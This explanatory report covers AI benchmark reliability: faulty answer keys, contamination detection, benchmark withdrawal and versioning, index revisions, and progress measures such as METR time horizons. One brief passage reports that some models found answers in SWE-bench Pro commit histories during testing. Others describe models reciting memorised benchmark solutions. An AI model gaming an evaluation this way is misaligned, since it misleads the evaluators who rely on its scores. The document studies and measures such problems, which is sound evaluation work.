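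A smaller correction in January 2026, to two faulty Tier 4 problems, shows how such fixes can change scores and rankings. The grader for one problem was wrong, and when Epoch AI regraded the old answers, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 gained credit. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI ran the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. Together the two problems were worth about four points, enough to separate models near the top. Hard problems with faults tend to lower the strongest models' scores most, because weaker models would have failed them anyway.

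The audit also helps show how far faulty problems could explain Epoch AI's October 2025 forecast that the models of the time would level off below 70%. The noise ceiling would have been 58% if every error Epoch AI later addressed had blocked the correct answer, or about 67% if only the "fatal" errors, found in a third of the problems, had done so. Some of those errors may have been harmless, which would make the ceiling higher.

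### Detecting leaked answers

The cleanest way to look for contamination is to keep some answers secret and compare scores on those problems with scores on the rest. In Tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but solutions to only 237 of them. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the other 53. That difference is not statistically significant. But with so few held-out solutions, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant, so the comparison could easily miss a leak that raised scores by ten points. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

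If nobody kept any test items private, testers can write new items of the same kind or reword the old ones. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions. But the new items may be harder, which would lower every model's score, even for models too old to have seen the originals. Rewording also does little when a model has memorised the substance of an answer. For example, GPT-5.2 would have the information about Django's `edit_only` parameter however the tester phrased the task.

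Publication dates can also help detect contamination. If a model does well on items published before its training data ends and much worse on later ones, contamination is a likely cause, especially if each model's scores drop at its own cutoff. This test needs a steady supply of dated items of similar difficulty. Companies may also keep training a model on newer material after the stated cutoff, which makes the comparison less clear. The method doesn't work for SWE-bench Verified because all of its tasks are older than the models people now want to compare.

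OpenAI tested whether models had memorised text from that benchmark. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the correct fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce this material. The models tested were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A separate model judged how much each one revealed, and another check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much itself.

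All three models tested reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a task's identification number, produced the new code and the lines where it belonged. Such details are hard to explain unless the models saw them in training. Failure to reproduce them would be weaker evidence that a model had not seen a task, because a model can benefit from something it has seen without being able to recite it, and some models may refuse to try. Reciting a task's description is weaker evidence of an unfair advantage than reciting its solution.

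A model that keeps matching wrong answer keys has probably seen them, because one that works out the questions properly should get different answers. GPT-5.2's 31 passes on near-impossible tasks are similar evidence, and probably the best measurement from the SWE-bench case.

None of these methods would catch a model that finds the answer during the test, as some did in SWE-bench Pro's commit histories. To catch this, testers have to read records of what the model did. They can also prevent it by removing the answers from the model's environment beforehand.

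### Finding faulty questions

People are still finding errors in the answer key for MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that appeared in 2020. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models. On 69 of them, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of those disputes, and the key was wrong every time. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had caught 34 of these errors, and the other 29 were new.

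Unanimous disagreement is therefore a strong sign of a wrong key, but it misses many errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in the questions the researchers compared. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases, so relying on unanimity alone would have missed 60% of the known errors.

Models can also agree on an answer because they share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to MMStar, a test of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairings. People therefore still have to check the flagged questions.

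A statistical method from educational testing can also flag questions on which the models disagree. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total really captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model:

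P(correct) = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. Under this formula, stronger models are more likely to answer every question correctly, so results on any two questions should be positively correlated. A question on which strong models do worse than weak ones breaks this pattern and is therefore suspect. Truong and colleagues ranked questions by their average correlation with the rest of the test and sent the 50 lowest in each of nine benchmarks to reviewers, most of them experts in the subject.

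Among the nine benchmarks, the highest share of flagged questions with real flaws was 84% (42 of 50). Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) wrongly presents this as the rate across all nine. In the paper, 5% is the share of invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but the article says that as many as one in 20 benchmarks are invalid.

Many of the flaws were in the grading. One GSM8K question asks for a price in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions, human reviewers found that about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. Of the questions o1 flagged as invalid, 98% were.

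The method needs a lot of data, ideally results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. It can also flag a good question just because it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. And it can't check questions that every model fails, which is where a check would be most useful. The results for those questions don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate.

Questions that every model fails are worth checking by hand. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked at VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. It counted an official answer as disputed if no more than three of the ten had given it. The official answer was disputed for 13% of all questions and for 53% of the questions that every model failed. One official answer was "photoshop", which only one of the ten people had given.

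Medical questions show a similar pattern. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited answer keys without knowing how other models had answered, and a second reviewer had instructions to defend the key. The reviewers doubted the key for 59 of the 94 questions that all 12 tested models missed and on which at least eight models gave the same alternative answer. No doctor has confirmed these judgements, so the 59 keys are only suspected to be wrong.

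*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to inspect tasks one at a time, much as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro. The agent can find faults that no one could locate from a table of scores, such as a task that depends on software missing from the test environment.

### When the test is to blame for a stalled score

If a score has stalled, the most useful first step is to read the items that the leading models still fail. If most of those items are faulty, the test is probably holding the score down. On SWE-bench Verified, 59.4% of the audited items that models failed were faulty, and the record was within three points of the noise ceiling. If most of the items are fair, the models still have room to improve, and it makes sense to wait for better models.

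Auditors should also check some of the items that models pass. If they check only the items that models fail and delete the faulty ones, every score rises and the lax or leaked items stay in. *From Small to Large* avoided part of this problem by mixing in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly.

Recalculating the scores on the sound questions alone also helps, although it may not change the ranking. In the medical study, removing all 125 doubtful questions raised every model's score by two or three points and changed the order only by separating two models that had been tied. But Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after a revision. The top models on a saturated test make so few real mistakes that a handful of bad questions can decide their order.

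Readers who can't see a benchmark's questions can look for an independent review. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a series of benchmark audits, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Later models can also show that an item is solvable. Once any model has legitimately solved an item, it cannot be impossible, so the noise ceiling is at least the share of items solved at least once. GPT-6 Astra and earlier models have together solved all 41 private problems in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4. Unless some of those answers leaked or the grader accepted wrong ones, the benchmark's noise ceiling is now 100%, and faulty questions do not explain earlier models' failures on those problems.

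## How should a benchmark be withdrawn or revised?

When a benchmark stops working, its makers can repair it, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, or tell people to stop using it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) found little guidance on how to choose. Their workshop paper, *Deprecating Benchmarks*, lists reasons for withdrawing a benchmark and sets out a procedure. Withdrawal, which the paper calls deprecation, a term from software engineering, is a public decision that people should no longer use a benchmark, or one version of it, for a stated purpose.

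### Seven reasons to withdraw a benchmark

The first two columns of the table summarise the paper's seven criteria. The last column adds a measurement evaluators could use for each criterion, where one exists.

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Possible measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation | The top models score too close to the ceiling to compare | Gap between the leading models, relative to chance error |
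| Contamination | Models have memorised items or answers | Difference between scores on leaked and private items |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers reward a shortcut | Score of a program that always gives the commonest answer |
| Annotation errors | The answer key is wrong | Share of faulty items in a random sample |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or AI has effectively solved it | None |
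| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification behind the test no longer fits real use | None |
| Semantic drift | The task or its labels have changed their meaning | Share of labels that new annotators would change |

Evaluators can count annotation errors and partly measure semantic drift, though San Joaquin and colleagues treat only saturation, contamination and statistical bias as quantitative, and the rest as problems of design or context. Their paper cites a review that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions, and in 57% of the virology questions it checked. To measure semantic drift, evaluators can have new annotators relabel a sample of old items.

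Deciding whether a task is obsolete or a benchmark's assumptions no longer hold takes judgement. A score can be accurate and still be useless to the person reading it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, gives causal reasoning the same weight as unscrambling letters, although few people building reasoning models care about that skill. The Needle-in-a-Haystack test requires a model to find one fact hidden in a long text, but real document-search systems usually have to collect several facts and reason about them.

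The paper sets no thresholds for its seven criteria. It compares them to case law, in which precedents build up over time. This flexibility makes sense, because a 5% error rate does little harm when models are 20 points apart but can decide the ranking when they are one point apart. But without thresholds, anyone who wants to keep a benchmark can always argue that its flaws aren't yet serious enough to act on.

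### The withdrawal procedure

The procedure starts with an assessment, which benchmark makers are meant to repeat regularly. They check whether top scores are levelling off, read published criticism and ask users for feedback. They then choose between partial and full withdrawal. In a partial withdrawal, they delete leaked items, correct wrong answers or rebalance the categories, and publish the result as a new version. They usually withdraw a benchmark fully if its task is obsolete or it rests on a false assumption, because correcting individual items wouldn't help.

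Next, the benchmark's makers write a report that explains the decision and the evidence for it. The report gives the date the withdrawal takes effect, names an alternative if one exists, and explains how to interpret old scores. It also lets researchers keep using the benchmark for approved purposes, such as studying benchmarks. Finally, the makers publish a notice wherever they first published the benchmark, much as a journal does when it retracts an article, and write directly to users who rely on the results for critical decisions.

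Someone other than a benchmark's makers may have to withdraw it. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a university group has run out of money and doesn't answer a safety institute's request, so the institute withdraws the group's chemistry benchmark itself. In another, the institute acts first because the matter is urgent. The group appeals, and a repaired version replaces the old one. The paper calls for every appeals process to have a contact person, a timeline and the option of reducing a full withdrawal to a partial one. It also suggests a review board of independent experts.

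A revised benchmark needs a new version number, which should appear beside its name whenever someone quotes a score. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend using a digital object identifier, the permanent code that journals give to articles. They would assume that any test run before a revision used the earlier version. Later results need an explicit version number, because a company may still have an old copy.

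The paper's sample notice for SWE-bench, which combines real faults with invented dates, shows how hard it is to name a good replacement. It announces the withdrawal in May 2025, effective in November, and directs users to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned that test the following February, and SWE-bench Pro in July. A notice that names a successor should therefore include a date for checking it. The sample notice is labelled partial, but in practice it is close to a full withdrawal, because it declares all earlier results invalid for comparison and cites a review that rejected 68.3% of the tasks it checked.

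One proposal is for the European Union's AI Office to keep lists of withdrawn benchmarks that test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The Office would review the tests that developers commonly use, publish a report on each withdrawal, hear appeals and notify national authorities. Companies selling models in the EU would then have a set time to update their models' documentation. Such lists would be especially useful for abandoned benchmarks, because nobody is left to withdraw them.

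The paper also suggests that blocking access to models tested on withdrawn benchmarks could get bad tests retired faster. This seems excessive, because an old score does little harm when a company reports it alongside scores from good new benchmarks. Requiring a visible label on the old score would probably be enough.

### Why old benchmarks survive

People often have good reasons to keep a benchmark that no longer works. Replacing it breaks the continuity of leaderboards and makes a company's earlier claims harder to defend. Companies have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models look good. The researchers who built it may resist because their reputations and software depend on it. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that no regulation requires anyone to reassess whether a benchmark is still valid.

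Announcements of new models provide some evidence of this. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the year's mentions of HLE came after that review.

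Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism seems to have little effect on a benchmark's popularity. The HLE figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because HLE had only appeared in January and its use would have been growing anyway when the review came out in the middle of the year. The criticism didn't stop developers from adopting HLE, but it may have slowed them down.

MMLU, which dates from 2020, is a clearer case. It was still the tenth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists it among the tests reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. In March, OpenAI reported GPT-5.4's results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, two months after Artificial Analysis had dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index.

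Warnings about MMLU's quality already existed. In 2024, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, such as explaining how to interpret a score and listing a contact person. MMLU came last with 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Developers continued to report results on both without mentioning this difference.

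A quality checklist can't show whether a benchmark is still useful. GPQA scored well on the *BetterBench* checklist, but two years later Artificial Analysis dropped its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, as saturated. *BetterBench* includes retirement as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life but has no scored criteria for it, because the benchmarks under review were still active. The checklist does cover whether the makers have confirmed in the past year that the code still works.

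Many other benchmarks disappear without a notice. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and that 38.5% each appeared in only one model release. Some of these may return, since the data cover only 2025. But when a benchmark is missing from a company's next announcement, readers can't tell whether the company found it faulty, saturated or unflattering.

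Developers had also fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. A company that tests its models on its own benchmark can also decide when to retire it. OpenAI gave up its own SWE-bench Verified only after scores had stalled.

### What Artificial Analysis changed in October 2026

Artificial Analysis ranks models but doesn't build them, so it has no product of its own to favor. Its Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into a single score, and it still has to choose between keeping that index stable and keeping it current. In September 2026, it explained that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable while companies launched major models. It then released two interim updates because models were improving so quickly, and announced a larger revision, version 5, on 27 October (Artificial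 Analysis, 2026).

| Test | Change in version 5 | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLE | Replaced by HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions instead of 2,500 | Described only as "refined" |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | Replaced by 40 of the 70 problems in a revised version | The other 30 were ones that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall and invented answers) | Cut from 6,000 questions to 3,000 | Some questions were saturated, public, ambiguous or wrong |
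| GDPval-AA (office tasks from 44 occupations) | Removed | None |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Removed | None |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | Removed | None |

Artificial Analysis also added FrontierCode 2.0, a set of private coding tasks, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. The three tests it removed had made up 25% of the previous version. It had listed all three as lacking a private test set, which probably explains some of the removals. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 45%. GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test as recently as June, so its removal deserved an explanation.

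Removing 30 easy problems from CritPt makes the test look harder than it is. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 remaining problems, which leaves the equivalent of 11.2 unsolved. If it still solves the 30 that were removed, it would score 84% on all 70, with the same 11.2 unsolved. Removing easy problems saves money and widens the gaps between scores, but it also increases the random error in those scores. To measure better models, CritPt's makers will have to add harder problems.

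Revisions also make scores from different versions incomparable. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 in August, on version 4.1.1, and 51 in September, on version 4.3. An earlier revision in January had lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. Conclusions can change along with the scores. On version 4.3, the best open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leader by three points. On version 5 the gap was 12 points, and the leading open model's weights had not yet been released.

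Replacing tests quickly is also risky, because outsiders have had little time to find faults in the new ones. FrontierCode 2.0 came out on the same day as version 5 and immediately received 15% of the weight. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on the new CritPt after its authors improved the grading.

Artificial Analysis puts old tests on a legacy list. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists 14, including SciCode, AA-LCR, GPQA Diamond and the original versions of HLE and CritPt. The notes separate tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which a newer version has superseded, from those such as MATH-500, which the company has retired from active reporting. The company's two pages disagree about which tests are legacy. Its catalogue, *AI Model Evaluations*, gives that label to GDPval-AA but not GPQA Diamond, while the methodology page does the reverse. Readers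 also can't learn from the label what a test is still useful for.

### A model expiry clause

San Joaquin and colleagues advise makers to plan for withdrawal when they create a benchmark. One way is to publish an expiry clause with the first version, before anyone has a score they want to protect. The clause below sets numerical thresholds for some of the paper's criteria. These are only starting points, since the right values depend on how small a difference the benchmark has to detect. The last column applies the clause to HLE-Diamond, using results from October 2026.

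| Part | Model wording | HLE-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | This version compares the leading public models on [ability]. The triggers below end only that use. | Comparing leading models on expert academic questions |
| Ceiling | Withdraw when the best score is within 5 points of the noise ceiling. | Best score 68%; the makers need to estimate the ceiling |
| Separation | Withdraw if two reviews in a row cannot separate the first and fifth models at 95% confidence. | Not triggered |
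| Faults | Audit 200 random items a year. Correct any faults in a new version, and withdraw if over 10% of items reject correct answers. | First audit due before the first review |
| Leaks | Remove leaked items. Withdraw if models do significantly better on published items than on equally hard private ones. | All questions are public, so the makers need private ones for comparison |
| Relevance | Each year, two outside experts confirm that the tasks and labels still suit the purpose. | One expert in science and one in the humanities |
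| Review date | Review every three months. This version expires if six months pass without a published review. | First review by 27 January 2027; expiry on 27 April without one |
| Responsible person | A named maintainer, with a deputy at another organisation. Neither works for a company whose models are in the ranking. | One person each from its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Successor | A named test, or "none yet". Run both tests on the same models for two reviews before the old one expires. | None yet |

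HLE-Diamond passes the separation test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 60%. The standard error of that difference is about 2.1 points, so the gap is almost four times what chance would typically produce. The fifth model trails the leader by at least as much as the third does.

The makers should also check the triggers separately for each half of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the 500 reasoning questions, so Opus's lead comes entirely from the 500 knowledge questions, where it scores 58% and Astra scores 50%. The reasoning half will probably expire first, and the makers could then withdraw it and keep the knowledge half.

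The fault audit is urgent because HLE has had wrong answers before. If 29% of the knowledge questions still had wrong answers, the rate FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71% on that half. The best model would then be 13 points below the highest achievable score, rather than 42 points below 100%. The real rate is probably lower, because FutureHouse checked only those two subjects and the makers have since revised the questions. If the fault rate were 10%, an audit of 200 questions would estimate it to within about four percentage points.

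Reviewing a benchmark every three months roughly matches the pace of progress. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) studied eight leading AI developers and 24 benchmarks, and found that a developer's score on a benchmark typically improves every 2.5 to 3.3 months. With yearly reviews, each developer could improve its score about four times before anyone checked whether the benchmark still worked.

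Automatic expiry is the most important part of the clause. At present, a benchmark usually stays in use until someone objects, and the people best placed to object may have moved on to other projects. Under the clause, it expires unless someone confirms that it still works. A small academic team might let a sound benchmark lapse because nobody had time to review it, which is why the clause requires a deputy. An occasional mistaken lapse is still acceptable, because the benchmark is easy to renew and automatic expiry can stop bad benchmarks from misleading people for years.

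### What withdrawn tests are still good for

There are good reasons to keep old tests. Even a saturated benchmark can rank weaker models and catch damage from updates. MMLU, for example, was the most popular benchmark for fully open-source models in the 2025 announcements. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that because benchmarks are comparatively cheap and quick, developers may run them regularly while building a model. Old tests also provide a long record of progress. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index that puts models released years apart on one scale, which requires old results as well as new ones.

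An old test can be retired from ranking the best models and kept for other uses if the withdrawal notice specifies which use has ended. In June 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of how precisely models follow instructions, from its index because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The company still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results.

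What a withdrawn test can still be used for depends on why it was withdrawn. If the only problem is saturation, all the other uses remain. A contaminated test can't measure a new model's ability, but a sudden drop in an existing system's score would still suggest that something has broken. Wrong answers in the key distort the results for every use until someone corrects them. If the task itself is obsolete, there may be little reason to keep running the test, but researchers will still need an archived copy to interpret old results.

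A notice can state a benchmark's status and remaining uses in a sentence or two. For GPQA Diamond, it might read: "This benchmark has been saturated since September 2026. It should not be used to rank leading models, but it is still suitable for smaller models and for checking updates."

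## How can progress be measured when each test expires?

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress. Within 14 months, for example, FrontierMath Tier 4 went from too hard to rank most leading models to too easy. Tracking progress over several years requires joining short-lived tests together or finding a measure that doesn't stop at 100%.

### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

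The Epoch Capabilities Index is a linked scale, which means a single scale of ability built from many benchmarks that share tested models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five authors work there. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

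C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in the Rasch model. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is steep if the items are all about equally hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy items with very hard ones.

Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or units. For example, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and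 its slope to 1. The published index uses different units, in which the leading models of September 2026 scored in the 160s.

A small invented example shows how the linking works. The old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | Not tested | 88% | 3 |

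The number inside σ is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's score. For the old test, this gives the first three models abilities of 0, 1 and 2. On the new test, Model 2's 12% converts to −2 and Model 3's 50% to 0, so α(1 − D) = −2 and α(2 − D) = 0. The new test therefore has a difficulty D of 2 and a slope α of 2. Model 4's 88% converts to 2, so 2(C − 2) = 2 and its ability C is 3.

Models 1 and 4 never took the same test, but the scale puts them three units apart. It also predicts that Model 4 would score about 95% on the old test and Model 1 about 2% on the new one.

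The link between tests depends on the accuracy of the shared results. If a better harness had raised Model 3's score on the new test from 50% to 62%, Model 4's estimated ability would have dropped from 3 to 2.6 without anyone retesting it. A single result matters much less with over a thousand scores, but many of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

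The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. Nearly all their early scores are low, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. Faulty items distort the high scores. The formula allows scores up to 100%, so if faulty items give a benchmark a noise ceiling of 76%, the formula places a model that solves every sound item only slightly above the benchmark's difficulty.

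Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula doesn't use dates, so the steady rise comes from the scores themselves.

Linked scores can change after publication because new results can move a model's estimate even if the model stays the same. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an index score of 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart gave it 166 in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Readers should therefore compare index scores only if they come from the same date.

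### How much a score can reveal

The same curve provides a criterion for when a test is still useful. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering an item correctly. If its ability rises slightly, p rises at a rate of αp(1 − p). The result of a single item is also subject to chance, with a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians measure how much a result reveals about ability by squaring the first quantity and dividing it by the second, which gives the Fisher information:

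I = α²p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls off equally on both sides.

| Score | Information compared with a score of 50% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% or 80% | 64% |
| 10% or 90% | 36% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% |

A test gives about a fifth as much information about a model that scores 95% as about one that scores 50%. A 400-item test on which the top models score 95% is therefore about as informative as a 76-item test on which they score 50%. A score of 5% is just as uninformative as 95%, so Tier 4 was a poor measure of the best model on the day the test came out.

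A reasonable rule is to rely on a benchmark for comparing models that score between about 15% and 85%, where it gives at least half of its maximum information. The best models can pass through this range quickly. The top score on Tier 4 rose from 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. If ability rose steadily along the curve during that time, the best model was in the range for only about seven of the 14 months.

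When a model scores near the ceiling, further gains in ability barely change its score, though a large drop would still show. On Tier 4's 41 problems, the error in a model's estimated ability is more than three times as large at a score of 97.6% as at 50%.

The formula assumes that the items are equally difficult. If half the items are trivial and the other half impossible, every model scores 50% and the scores don't distinguish between them. For a given slope, p(1 − p) is therefore an upper limit. Testers who have item-by-item results should add up the information from each item instead.

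### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates the human time for each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The formula is close to the one behind Epoch AI's index, except that a task's difficulty is based on human working time instead of other models' scores.

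Hours are easier to understand than index points, and a time horizon has no maximum. But METR can find the 50% point only if it has enough tasks that a model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Even with the larger suite, the newest models failed relatively few tasks.

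The estimates became much less precise as models neared the top of the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought that forecast was much too low.

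METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half eight-hour days, surprisingly close to Cotra's original forecast, although the tasks have changed.

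The full title of the November update adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). METR also added a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

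### How far to trust the doubling time

The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. METR's original figure, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months. For models since 2023, the old suite gave 165 days and the January suite gave 131. The January suite gave 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two January figures, so it doesn't by itself show that progress sped up during 2026.

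Changing the tasks had a much larger effect on individual models. In the January update, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, also found a fairly stable trend but unstable individual figures. It accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, whereas METR treats those times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

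The trend holds even if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, because that error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, as it might if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

Equal multiples of task time may not represent equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When horizons double quickly, part of the reason may be that difficulty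 rises little over that range of task times.

Continuing to measure progress this way will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, tasks would have to be about ten times as long a year later to be equally hard for the best models. The same exercise would then cost over ten million dollars, and each attempt would take a person eight weeks of full-time work.

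### Renewing the items

Regularly replacing a benchmark's items can keep it useful for longer. LiveCodeBench takes new problems from programming contests and records their dates, so testers can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveBench similarly draws on recent material from several subjects. New items protect against contamination, but they don't help much against saturation unless they are also harder. Both benchmarks rated high on the saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues.

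Renewal also makes scores harder to compare over time. On a test with a slope of 1, a model that scores 50% on one batch of items will score about 43% on a batch that is 0.3 units harder, so the same model appears to have declined. Testers can correct for this by running several models on both batches, as in the example with four models, but only while the older models are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the January update, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

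In 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a platform for building adversarial tests. People wrote questions to fool a current model, other people checked that the questions were fair, and later rounds used stronger models. This ensured that the questions were difficult at first. But choosing questions because one model fails them biases the test against that model, so comparisons with other models are unfair.

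Simple questions that models still get wrong are becoming harder to find. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one grade-school mathematics question wrong, and that some models suggest walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. But on SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions, models came close to the average human score within about a year and a half. According to the newsletter, these mistakes will probably matter little in practice because models can often catch them during longer work.

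### Much harder items

Makers can also start with a test that almost no model can do. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch. They also cite a suggestion from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero even after a threefold improvement.

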